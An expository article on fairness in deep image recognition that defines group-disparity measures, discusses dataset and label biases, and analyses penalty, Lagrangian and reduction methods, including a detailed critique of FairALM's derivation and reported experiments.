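# Training objectives and sampling rules that reduce group disparities in deep image recognition

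## Group disparities in image recognition and how they are measured

Image recognition means sorting pictures into classes, such as smiling and non-smiling faces, or benign and malignant skin lesions. The usual tool is a deep neural network, which learns from labelled examples. A network with high average accuracy can still make far more mistakes on pictures of some people than others, and the people it misclassifies often share a gender, age, race or skin type. Researchers call this a group disparity, and many have tried to reduce it by changing how the network trains.

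*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) drew wide attention to the problem. It tested three commercial products that classify gender from faces, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by skin type and gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Existing test sets made such failures easy to miss because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of those in Adience, a gender classification benchmark.

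Disparities persist in newer systems. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned ordinary networks with unusual care and still measured an accuracy gap of 6.76 percentage points between men and women in detecting wavy hair. Llama 4 Scout, a large general-purpose model that Meta released in 2025, had a gap of 7.62 points on the same task. In dermatology, the December 2025 meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports a pooled AUC deficit of 0.07 on darker skin. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

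### Ordinary training

Each image $x$ has a class $y$ and a sensitive attribute $s$, such as gender. Researchers compare performance across the values of $s$. Images with the same $s$ form a group. Images with the same $y$ and $s$ form a cell, so two classes and two genders give four cells.

A network $f_\theta$ turns $x$ into a probability for each class, using a large set of adjustable numbers $\theta$. A loss $\ell$ scores each answer. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training images:

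$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The search proceeds by minibatch gradient descent. At each step the training program draws a small random batch $B$ of images, perhaps 256 of them, works out in which direction the average loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves $\theta$ a little way in that direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

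Here $\eta$ is the step size. The attribute $s$ appears nowhere in either formula. It still matters, as one can see by regrouping the sum by cell, with $n_{y,s}$ for the number of images in a cell and $L_{y,s}$ for their average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{y,s} \frac{n_{y,s}}{n}\, L_{y,s}(\theta)$$

Each cell counts in proportion to its size. A cell with 1% of the images has 1% of the say.

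### Why the errors come out unequal

A shortage of training images from one group is enough on its own to produce a disparity. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a network to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They held the number of images and the number of cases of each disease fixed and varied only the share of women, in steps of 25 percentage points. When one gender supplied a quarter of the training images, average performance on that gender was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. The imbalance did not measurably help the majority, since a balanced set worked about as well for each gender as a set drawn entirely from that gender.

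A second cause is a class that correlates with the attribute. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is the standard example. According to the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), its training set has 22,880 women who are blond and 71,629 who are not, and 1,387 men who are blond and 66,874 who are not. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can lower its average loss by treating signs of maleness as evidence against blond hair. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained an ordinary network to recognize blond hair and got 94.8% accuracy on the whole test set but 41.1% on the worst cell. Only 180 of the 19,962 test images show blond men, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy.

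That network had classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in its worst cell, so the failure showed only on new faces. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network with a stronger penalty on large weights, which kept it from fitting every training image. With ordinary training under this penalty, accuracy on the rare cell, which was the worst, fell to 40.4% even on the training images, while average accuracy stayed above 95%.

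Disparities can also come from the images and their labels. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings expose lighter skin better. Some signs of disease may also be harder to see on some bodies. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, tested this by training separate models on equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma. The model for darker skin had lower sensitivity and specificity, according to the summary in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025). With 150 images in each set, the result is suggestive at best, but this is the right kind of experiment because equal numbers rule out scarcity as the explanation.

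Faulty labels work in a less obvious way. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, took eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a sensitive attribute and, in one group only, relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients as healthy. They trained on the corrupted labels and tested on clean ones. The damage depended on how easily a network can tell the groups apart from the image, which follows from the law of total probability:

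$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(y \mid x, s)\, p(s \mid x)$$

If the image reveals the group, $p(s \mid x)$ is close to 0 or 1 and the network can learn a separate rule for each group, including a wrong rule from faulty labels. If it doesn't, both groups share one rule, and the clean labels of one group mostly offset the faulty labels of the other. In Jones and Glocker's tests, sex was hard to predict from photographs of the retina (an AUC of 0.642) and easy to predict from chest X-rays (up to 0.986). They found no significant loss of accuracy when the AUC was below 0.9, but above that the loss in the mislabelled group tended to grow with the AUC.

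These causes call for different remedies, but a measured disparity doesn't show which of them produced it. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that where disease really looks different in two groups, it may not be equally predictable in both, so a performance gap alone is weak evidence of a fault in the algorithm.

### Five measures

Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and take two groups, $s=0$ and $s=1$. Demographic parity holds when each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The gap is

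$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \big|P(\hat y = 1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

The true class plays no part in it. Equal opportunity brings the true class in, by asking for the same true positive rate, $\text{TPR}_s = P(\hat y = 1 \mid y=1, s)$, in each group:

$$\Delta_{\text{EOpp}} = \big|\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1\big|$$

Equalized odds asks in addition for the same false positive rate, $\text{FPR}_s = P(\hat y = 1 \mid y=0, s)$. A common way to reduce the two requirements to one number is to average them:

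$$\Delta_{\text{EOdds}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1\big| + \big|\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1\big|\Big)$$

The remaining two measures use plain accuracy, $\text{Acc}_s = P(\hat y = y \mid s)$. The accuracy gap is $\max_s \text{Acc}_s - \min_s \text{Acc}_s$, and worst-group accuracy is $\min_s \text{Acc}_s$. Worst-group accuracy is the only one of the five measures for which higher values are better.

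*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because demographic parity has two serious defects. A lender can satisfy parity by accepting creditworthy applicants from one group and uncreditworthy applicants from the other, provided the acceptance rates match. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier if the positive class is more common in one group than in the other, whereas equalized odds always permits one.

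The measures can diverge widely. In an invented example, two models screen photographs of skin lesions for malignancy. Groups 0 and 1 each have 200 images, with 100 malignant in group 0 and 40 in group 1.

| Model | Group | Malignant, flagged | Malignant, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| A | 1 | 36 | 4 | 12 | 148 |
| B | 0 | 70 | 30 | 6 | 94 |
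| B | 1 | 28 | 12 | 24 | 136 |

Model A has true positive rates of 95% (95/100) and 90% (36/40) in the two groups, and false positive rates of 5% (5/100) and 7.5% (12/160). Model B has true positive rates of 70% in both groups and false positive rates of 6% and 15%. The measures, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Fairer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 50 − 24 = 26 | 38 − 26 = 12 | B |
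| Equal opportunity gap | 95 − 90 = 5 | 70 − 70 = 0 | B |
| Equalized odds gap | (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75 | (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 | A |
| Accuracy gap | 95 − 92 = 3 | 82 − 82 = 0 | B |
| Worst-group accuracy | 92 | 82 | A |

Model B scores better on three of the five measures, and two of its gaps are zero. But it misses 30% of the malignant lesions in each group, and patients in both groups would be better off with model A. Critics call this pattern levelling down. A perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 30 points, worse than either model, because 50% of the lesions in group 0 are malignant, compared with 20% in group 1.

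### One name, several quantities

Papers use these names loosely, so comparing numbers across them can be badly misleading. *FairALM* (Lokhande, Akash and colleagues, 2020) defines "demographic parity" through the difference in error rates between groups, which is the accuracy gap. By that definition, model B has perfect demographic parity, although it flags 38% of one group and 26% of the other.

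"Worst group" is just as ambiguous. Sagawa and colleagues call each combination of class and attribute a group, so their worst-group accuracy of 41.1% is the accuracy on the worst cell. On the invented data, accuracy on the worst cell is 90% under model A and 70% under model B. Tan and colleagues use the same term for the worse of two whole groups, and on their medical datasets they measure AUC instead of accuracy.

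Tan and colleagues also report parity and equalized odds as one minus the gap, so higher is better. Model A's parity gap of 26 would appear in their tables as 74. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports equalized odds as a gap, so lower is better, and averages the difference over every true class, every predicted class and every pair of groups. With two classes this equals the average of the true and false positive gaps, and with more classes it shrinks. Suppose that, for each of seven classes, one group gets the right answer 7 points less often than the other, and the missing predictions are spread over the six wrong answers. Tan and colleagues compare only the rates of correct answers, so their gap is 7 points. Park and colleagues average over all seven predicted classes, so the 7-point difference in correct answers and the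 7 points spread over the wrong ones give (7 + 7)/7, or 2 points.

### Before, during and after training

Developers can address a disparity at three stages. The first is before training, when they can change the data by collecting more images of an underrepresented group, repeating or reweighting existing images, or generating synthetic ones. The network then trains as usual.

After training, one can change how the network's scores become decisions without changing the network. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting a separate threshold for each group, sometimes with randomization. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false and true positive rates, so the method must find a pair of rates that the model can achieve in both. Finding the best such pair takes little computation because it is a small linear programme. The method requires each person's $s$ at decision time, and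 it cannot improve the scores themselves. If the model separates the classes less well in one group, the other group's performance must be lowered to a pair of rates that is achievable in the first.

Acting during training changes $\theta$ itself, so in principle the network can learn features that work better for the group it serves badly. Lokhande and colleagues argue for it on the ground that it gives the most control over the model. The price is a more complicated training procedure and, as a rule, a label for $s$ on the training images. Four families of methods work this way:

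- Penalties and constraints put the gap into the training objective, so that gradient descent lowers it along with the error.
- Adaptive sampling uses the network's current results on each group or cell to decide what the next minibatch contains.
- Invariance methods train the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a vector, so that the vector carries no information about $s$.
- Contrastive methods train the encoder on comparisons between images, drawing together those of the same class and choosing the comparisons so that information about $s$ does not help.

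Sampling can belong to either of the first two stages. Tan and colleagues classify resampling as a change to the data, which fits when the mix is fixed before training. But an adaptive rule operates during training, because it uses the partly trained network to choose which examples to draw.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few public datasets. Researchers usually reduce both the target and the attribute to two values.

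| Dataset | Images | Usual target | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | about 200,000 celebrity faces | attractive, blond hair or wavy hair | gender; sometimes young or not |
| UTKFace | over 20,000 faces | gender | race (white or not); sometimes age |
| FairFace | about 100,000 faces | race, in seven classes | gender |
| HAM10000 | about 10,000 magnified skin lesions | malignant or benign | age (under 60 or not) |
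| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 clinical skin photographs | malignant or benign | skin type (I–III or IV–VI) |

A large dataset can still have very few images for some combinations of group and label. Park and colleagues dropped "heavy makeup" as a CelebA target because the test set has only 22 men who wear it, so changing one prediction would shift accuracy for that group by more than four points. Malignant cases make up about 14% of the images in both skin datasets, and splitting them by age or skin type leaves even fewer in each group.

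The labels warrant as much caution as the counts. Fitzpatrick17k draws its images from two online atlases. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that two dermatologists checked 504 of them and judged 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the stated disease and 3.4% mislabelled. Annotators who were not dermatologists assigned the skin types, according to *CIRCLe* (2022), and light skin types far outnumber dark ones. The Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), was originally designed to classify how skin reacts to sun, and three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white.

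Gender labels are cruder still. In most image datasets they record an annotator's impression of the picture, and Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that the field has studied gender only as a binary variable. Equal accuracy for "male" and "female" in CelebA is therefore no evidence of how accurate a method is for people whom those two labels misdescribe.

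"Attractive" is the most awkward target. It is popular partly because ordinary training performs so unevenly on it. In 2022, Park and colleagues measured an equalized odds gap of 27.8 points between men and women. Paid adult annotators supplied CelebA's attribute labels, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), and no fact about a face determines whether an "Attractive" label is correct. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both treat the label $y$ as the truth, so a classifier that satisfies them on this task agrees with the annotators' taste equally often for men and for women. If the annotators judged women by one standard and men by another, a classifier that reproduces both standards still satisfies both criteria perfectly.

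## Penalties and constraints on the gap between groups

The most direct way to shrink a gap during training is to add it to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + c\,\Delta(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss of ordinary training, $\Delta$ is one of the gaps defined earlier, and $c$ is a fixed number that sets the gap's weight. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, call this gap regularization. It leaves the network architecture unchanged and adds little computation to each training step. But it requires a version of the gap that gradient descent can use and a good value for $c$, both of which are harder to find than they seem.

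### Why the gap needs a surrogate

True positive rates and accuracies are counts divided by totals. When $\theta$ changes by a tiny amount, almost every image stays on the same side of the decision threshold, so the count doesn't move and its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Gradient descent gets no direction from it. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Chuang and Mroueh replace the yes-or-no decision with the network's score $f_\theta(x)$, which lies between 0 and 1, so that the demographic parity gap becomes a difference between mean scores:

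$$\Delta(\theta) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x) \mid s=0] - \mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x) \mid s=1]\,\big|$$

For equalized odds they take the same difference within each true class and add the two results.

The surrogate gap can be zero even when the real gap is large. Suppose four people in group 0 all score 0.6, while in group 1 two people score 0.9 and two score 0.3. The mean is 0.6 in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.5, all of group 0 and only half of group 1 get a positive prediction, a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points. Passing the scores through a steep S-shaped curve would match the decisions more closely, but the curve is almost flat away from the threshold, so the gradient vanishes again.

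### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

The weight $c$ sets how much extra loss is accepted for a smaller gap, and nobody knows the right value in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are unsuitable when a requirement must be met, partly because finding the right weight takes so much computation. When the target was a network with half its parameters at zero, a bisection search over $c$ needed seven full training runs to get within a percentage point.

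There may also be no weight that gives the best permitted solution. Their example has a single variable $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with $\cos x$ as the loss and $\sin x$ as the gap, which may not exceed 0.5. The best permitted choice is $x = \pi/6$, where the loss is 0.87. The penalty method instead minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any positive $c$ this curve is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the gap is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, where the gap is zero but the loss is at its highest. No value of $c$ leads to $\pi/6$. This can also happen with a neural network, because its loss and gap aren't convex (bowl-shaped) functions of $\theta$. One can't check for the problem beforehand, because that would require knowing the best loss for each level of the gap.

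Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit on the gap supports accountability because outsiders can check it. A developer who lowers $c$ also relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning.

### From a fixed weight to a multiplier

The alternative is to state the limit $\epsilon$ and let training find the weight. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(\Delta(\theta) - \epsilon\big)$$

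The expression being optimised is called the Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ is its multiplier. If the gap exceeds $\epsilon$, the maximum over $\lambda$ is infinite, so the minimum over $\theta$ must lie elsewhere. If the gap is below $\epsilon$, the best $\lambda$ is zero and only the loss remains. One can read this as a game in which one player picks the network and the other picks the multiplier. Training alternates their moves:

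$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\Delta(\theta) - \epsilon)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta\big(L(\theta) + \lambda\,\Delta(\theta)\big)$$

From here on, $\eta$ is the step size for the multiplier $\lambda$, and $\tau$ is the step size for the network. While the gap exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the gap gets more weight. When the gap is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. A fixed weight is the special case $\eta = 0$, where $\lambda$ stays at its starting value.

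The step size $\eta$ must still be chosen, but a wider range of values works than for $c$. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried met this constraint, while the multiplier method met it with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

The multiplier $\lambda$ can also fail to settle. In the cosine example, the best response to any $\lambda$ below 1 is $x = \pi/2$, which violates the limit and pushes $\lambda$ up. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the best response jumps to $x = 0$, which is well within the limit, so $\lambda$ falls again. Ramirez and colleagues reached $\pi/6$ only with a controller that damps the multiplier by reacting to the latest violation as well as the accumulated total.

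### Mixtures of classifiers

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoided the jumping by allowing a randomized classifier, which draws one model from a mixture for each prediction. Average loss and average gap are then linear in the mixing proportions, and the game has an equilibrium. In the cosine example, choosing $x = 0$ half the time and $x = \pi/2$ the other half gives an average gap of exactly 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, compared with a loss of 0.87 for the best single choice.

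The method is called a reduction because it turns fair classification into a series of ordinary weighted problems:

1. Set a multiplier for each constraint, with exponentially more weight on the constraints that earlier rounds violated most.
2. Train a classifier on data in which a positive prediction carries a surcharge that depends on the person's group.
3. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ by changing strategy, and return the mixture of all the classifiers trained so far.

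For demographic parity with two groups, the penalty adjustments $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ for positive predictions satisfy $p_0\delta_0 + p_1\delta_1 = 0$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the data. If group 0 makes up 80% of the data and the penalty for a positive prediction there rises by 0.05, the penalty for a positive prediction in group 1 falls by 0.20.

The guarantee holds, but it can require a lot of training. Each round trains a new classifier, and the number of rounds in this case is at most $16B^2\log(5)/\nu^2$, where $B$ caps the total size of the multipliers. With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the bound is about 26 million rounds. This is a worst case, and Agarwal and colleagues had no trouble with logistic regression and decision trees on tables of census, court and law-school records. But even thirty rounds would mean training and storing thirty image networks.

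Their analysis also shows how group size limits the guarantees any such method can give. For equalized odds, the bound on the error in meeting the constraint typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in each combination of group and label. CelebA's training set has about 48 times as many non-blond men as blond men, so the bound is about seven times larger for blond men.

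Researchers are still developing the approach for tabular data. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extended it to more than two classes and to several fairness definitions at once.

### Using the real counts where possible

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) proposes a proxy-Lagrangian, which uses a surrogate for the gap in only one of the two updates above. The network trains on the surrogate because its update needs the gap's gradient. The multiplier's update needs only the gap's value, which can be computed directly by counting the real decisions. The multiplier therefore stops rising once the real limit holds, even if the surrogate still overstates the violation.

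They tested this with linear models that predicted whether a person in US census data earns over $50,000, and evaluated the models on new data. The constraint was a form of equal opportunity. Among people who earn that much, each group's rate of positive predictions had to be at least 95% of the overall rate.

| Training method | Error | Rate for Black people, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 81.6% |
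| Surrogate in both updates | 15.5% | 111% |
| Surrogate in the network's update only | 14.2% | 94.9% |

Training overshot the target by 16 points and lost accuracy when both updates used the surrogate. When the multiplier's update used the real counts instead, training met the target almost exactly, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

The last two rows are each a mixture of three models. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. For neural networks, they suggest running gradient descent in practice as though the problem were convex, but they say this has no guarantee.

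### FairALM

Lokhande and colleagues designed FairALM, named for the augmented Lagrangian method, to train image networks and return a single network. It starts from the same game. Let $e$ be the classifier's error, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the average losses of the two groups, and $d = \mu_0 - \mu_1$ the signed gap. For equal opportunity, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ cover only images of the positive class. The constraint is $d = 0$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can take either sign.

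In the plain Lagrangian $e + \lambda d$, the best $\lambda$ is infinite unless $d$ is exactly zero. FairALM subtracts a term that ties $\lambda$ to its current value $\lambda_t$:

$$e + \lambda d - \frac{(\lambda - \lambda_t)^2}{2\eta}$$

This has a finite maximum over $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d - \frac{\lambda - \lambda_t}{\eta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \lambda_t + \eta d$$

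Putting that value back in leaves an objective for the network:

$$e + (\lambda_t + \eta d)\,d - \frac{(\eta d)^2}{2\eta} \;=\; e + \lambda_t d + \frac{\eta}{2}\,d^2$$

This is the classical augmented Lagrangian, which combines a penalty on the squared gap with a multiplier that accumulates past violations. The gradient of the squared penalty shrinks as the gap closes, so the penalty alone would need a very large weight to drive $d$ to zero. The multiplier term supplies the rest of the gradient.

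The algorithm for deep networks goes as follows.

1. Set $\lambda_0 = 0$ and initialise the network's weights $w$.
2. Draw a minibatch and compute the surrogate loss $\hat e$ on all of it, and the averages $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$ for each group.
3. Compute the gradient of $\hat e + (\lambda_t + \eta)\,\hat\mu_0 + (\eta - \lambda_t)\,\hat\mu_1$ with respect to $w$.
4. Move $w$ against that gradient with step size $\tau$.
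5. Update the multiplier to $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1)$, with the averages taken from the updated network.
6. Go back to step 2, and after the last round return the final network.

In one set of experiments, Lokhande and colleagues updated the network five times for each update of the multiplier. They also increased $\eta$ by about 1% at a time.

Step 3 doesn't match the derivation. Multiplied out, its objective is

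$$\hat e + \lambda_t\,(\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1) + \eta\,(\hat\mu_0 + \hat\mu_1)$$

The sum of the two group losses replaces the squared gap. In their appendix, Lokhande and colleagues justify this by Jensen's inequality, on the ground that the surrogate is convex and non-negative, and call the result a convenient upper bound. Jensen's inequality doesn't imply this bound, but a simpler argument does when the gap is small enough. Non-negative losses satisfy $|d| \le \mu_0 + \mu_1$, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2 \le \mu_0 + \mu_1$ whenever $|d|$ is at most 2. That condition always holds for a surrogate between 0 and 1, but it can fail for cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

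Even where the bound holds, minimizing the two terms favors different networks. The squared gap is zero whenever the groups perform equally, even if both perform badly, while the sum is zero only when both groups have no loss, and it includes no penalty for inequality. At $\lambda_t = 0$, step 3 is ordinary training plus an extra term that weights both groups equally regardless of size. FairALM as implemented is therefore closer to reweighting the groups, with weights that change during training, than to an augmented Lagrangian.

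One update shows the difference. Take $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$, so the extra weights in the first step are 0.5 on each group. Suppose the group losses are then 0.20 and 0.40. The gap is −0.20, the multiplier moves to $0 + 0.5 \times (-0.20) = -0.10$, and the next extra weights are $-0.10 + 0.5 = 0.4$ on group 0 and $0.5 + 0.10 = 0.6$ on group 1. The squared form would have used $\lambda_t + \eta d = -0.20$ on group 0 and $+0.20$ on group 1. If the groups are equally large, and the loss in $\hat e$ is the same one, $\hat e$ adds 0.5 to each weight:

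| Objective | Total weight on group 0 | Total weight on group 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairALM as implemented | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Squared gap, as derived | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

FairALM has a much milder effect here, but its multiplier keeps accumulating as long as the gap persists. If the gap stayed at −0.20, after eleven updates $\lambda$ would be −1.1 and the total weight on group 0 would be −0.1. From then on, gradient descent would directly worsen group 0's results.

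### What the convergence bound covers

Lokhande and colleagues prove a bound for a simpler algorithm, which chooses from a finite list of classifiers and divides the multiplier's step by the round number $t$. After $T$ rounds, the average of both players' moves is within $\nu$ of an equilibrium. With $\eta = 1/T$, $\nu$ shrinks in proportion to $(\log T)^2/T$. They present this as a strict improvement on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate of Agarwal and colleagues.

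The faster rate comes with steps so small that the multiplier has little effect. With steps of size $|d|/(Tt)$ and a gap of at most 1, the multiplier stays within 0.008 of zero over 1,000 rounds. At that level, a gap of 100 percentage points counts for no more than 0.8 percentage points of error, so the algorithm will pick more or less the most accurate classifier whatever its gap. The bound still holds because it concerns an equilibrium of the augmented game, which barely penalises a gap when $\eta$ is this small. Lokhande and colleagues also give a version with a larger $\eta$, which lets the multiplier grow large enough to affect the choice of classifier. Its rate is $\sqrt{\log T / T}$, slightly slower than that of Agarwal and colleagues.

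Neither version extends to deep networks. The first step of each round finds the best classifier on the list, and the list of all networks of a given shape is far too long to search. Lokhande and colleagues argue heuristically that gradient descent on a very large network will still find a good enough minimum, and that it behaves like approximate sampling from a distribution over networks. The theorem also applies to a mixture of classifiers and assumes exact values of $e$ and $d$, while the deep-network algorithm returns its last network, uses a surrogate and estimates everything from minibatches.

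### What the 2020 experiments found

All of the image experiments imposed equal opportunity. On CelebA, Lokhande and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, with "attractive" as the target and gender as the attribute. They compared it with published results for Fairness GAN, which generates synthetic training data, and for a 2019 method by Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas.

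| CelebA, 2020 (%) | Fairness GAN | Quadrianto and colleagues | FairALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 26.6 | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 22.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Positives missed, women | 21.2 | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| Positives missed, men | 43.7 | 25.2 | 17.0 |

FairALM has the smallest gap and missed fewer positives in both groups, so it didn't level down on the measure it was trained for. Compared with the method of Quadrianto and colleagues, it missed 6.2 points fewer positives among women and 8.2 fewer among men, but it made slightly more errors overall, so it must have produced more false positives. If half the faces carry the label, its false positive rate was about 7 to 9 points higher. A good part of FairALM's advantage may come from labelling more people attractive, because equal opportunity ignores false positives. The comparison also doesn't include the same network trained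 without a constraint.

The second dataset was imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled by activity. Lokhande and colleagues chose pairs of verbs, one skewed towards men and the other towards women, and trained a network to tell them apart. Each entry below gives the error and then the equal opportunity gap, in per cent.

| Verb pair | Ordinary training | Fixed squared penalty | Plain multiplier | FairALM |
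|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking or driving | 17.9 / 7.1 | 14.3 / 14.0 | 2.4 / 3.5 | 3.6 / 0.0 |
| Shaving or moisturizing | 23.6 / 4.2 | 23.6 / 1.3 | 12.4 / 12.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 |
| Washing or saluting | 12.8 / 25.9 | 10.9 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 |
| Assembling or hanging | 7.5 / 15.0 | 5.0 / 21.6 | 5.0 / 5.8 | 2.5 / 0.0 |

The four gaps of exactly zero are probably due to small test sets. Every error rate reported for cooking and driving is a multiple of 1/84 (17.9% is 15/84 and 3.6% is 3/84), which suggests a test set of 84 images. On a set that size, FairALM would have made three mistakes and the plain multiplier two. With so few mistakes, a zero gap most likely means that the network missed no cooking images of either men or women, which is a good result but weak evidence of how it would perform on a larger set.

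The plain multiplier had the lower error on three of the four pairs. Lokhande and colleagues write that FairALM had both a lower error and a smaller gap on shaving and moisturizing, but their table lists its error as 20.0%, against 12.4% for the plain multiplier. Oddly, adding a constraint cut the error on cooking and driving from 17.9% to 3.6%. A constraint narrows the choice of networks. It can help on new images by discouraging shortcuts, but an improvement that large suggests that the unconstrained network was poorly trained.

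The third test pooled chest X-rays from two hospitals, 138 from Montgomery County in the United States and 662 from Shenzhen in China. The task was to detect tuberculosis, and the sensitive attribute was the hospital, because each site's machines leave traces in the images that a network can learn instead of the disease. The unconstrained network soon reached 100% accuracy in training, but its results on test images varied widely from run to run. FairALM's results varied less, with lower error and a smaller gap. The test set held a quarter of the images, including about 35 from Montgomery, and only some of those patients had tuberculosis. Changing one prediction among them moves the gap by at least 3 points.

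The way Lokhande and colleagues selected their results adds to these doubts. They reported the smallest gap among settings whose accuracy was at least 90% of the best. If the best run is 76% accurate, any run above 68.4% qualifies. The smallest of several noisy gaps will usually be smaller than that run's true gap, unless researchers measure it again on new images.

The evidence for FairALM's stability is more convincing. On CelebA, training with the fixed squared penalty failed to converge for weights above 1, while FairALM gave similar results over a wide range of $\eta$. The swap in step 3 may partly explain this difference, for a reason related to minibatches.

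### The noise in a minibatch

All of these methods estimate the gap from the images in one batch, which contains very few images from a rare cell. A cell with 5% of the data supplies an average of 1.6 images to a batch of 32. About 19% of batches will have none, and another 33% will have exactly one, which makes the estimated true positive rate either 0% or 100%. A batch of 256 has about 13 images from the cell. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate then has a standard deviation of 11 points, larger than most of the gaps these methods are supposed to close. Reducing it to 1 point would require 1,600 images from the cell, or a batch of 32,000.

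Noise of this kind does more harm to some objectives than to others. An estimate $\hat d$ that is right on average, but noisy, gives a squared gap that is too large on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat d^{\,2}\big] = d^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat d)$$

Even when the true gap is zero, the penalty is positive, and the network can lower it by making its outputs less variable, which is unrelated to fairness. The absolute value in the gap regulariser has the same defect. Cotter and colleagues make the related point that when a penalty applies only if a constraint is violated, checking for a violation requires a pass through the whole dataset.

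The multiplier term $\lambda \hat d$ doesn't have this problem, because it is linear in $\hat d$ and errors in opposite directions cancel. The multiplier also averages over time. If batch estimates scatter by 30 points around a true gap of 5, the accumulated signal exceeds the accumulated noise after about $(30/5)^2 = 36$ batches. FairALM's step 3 is also linear in the group losses. Lokhande and colleagues may have dropped the squared gap for a doubtful reason, but the resulting method suits minibatch training better.

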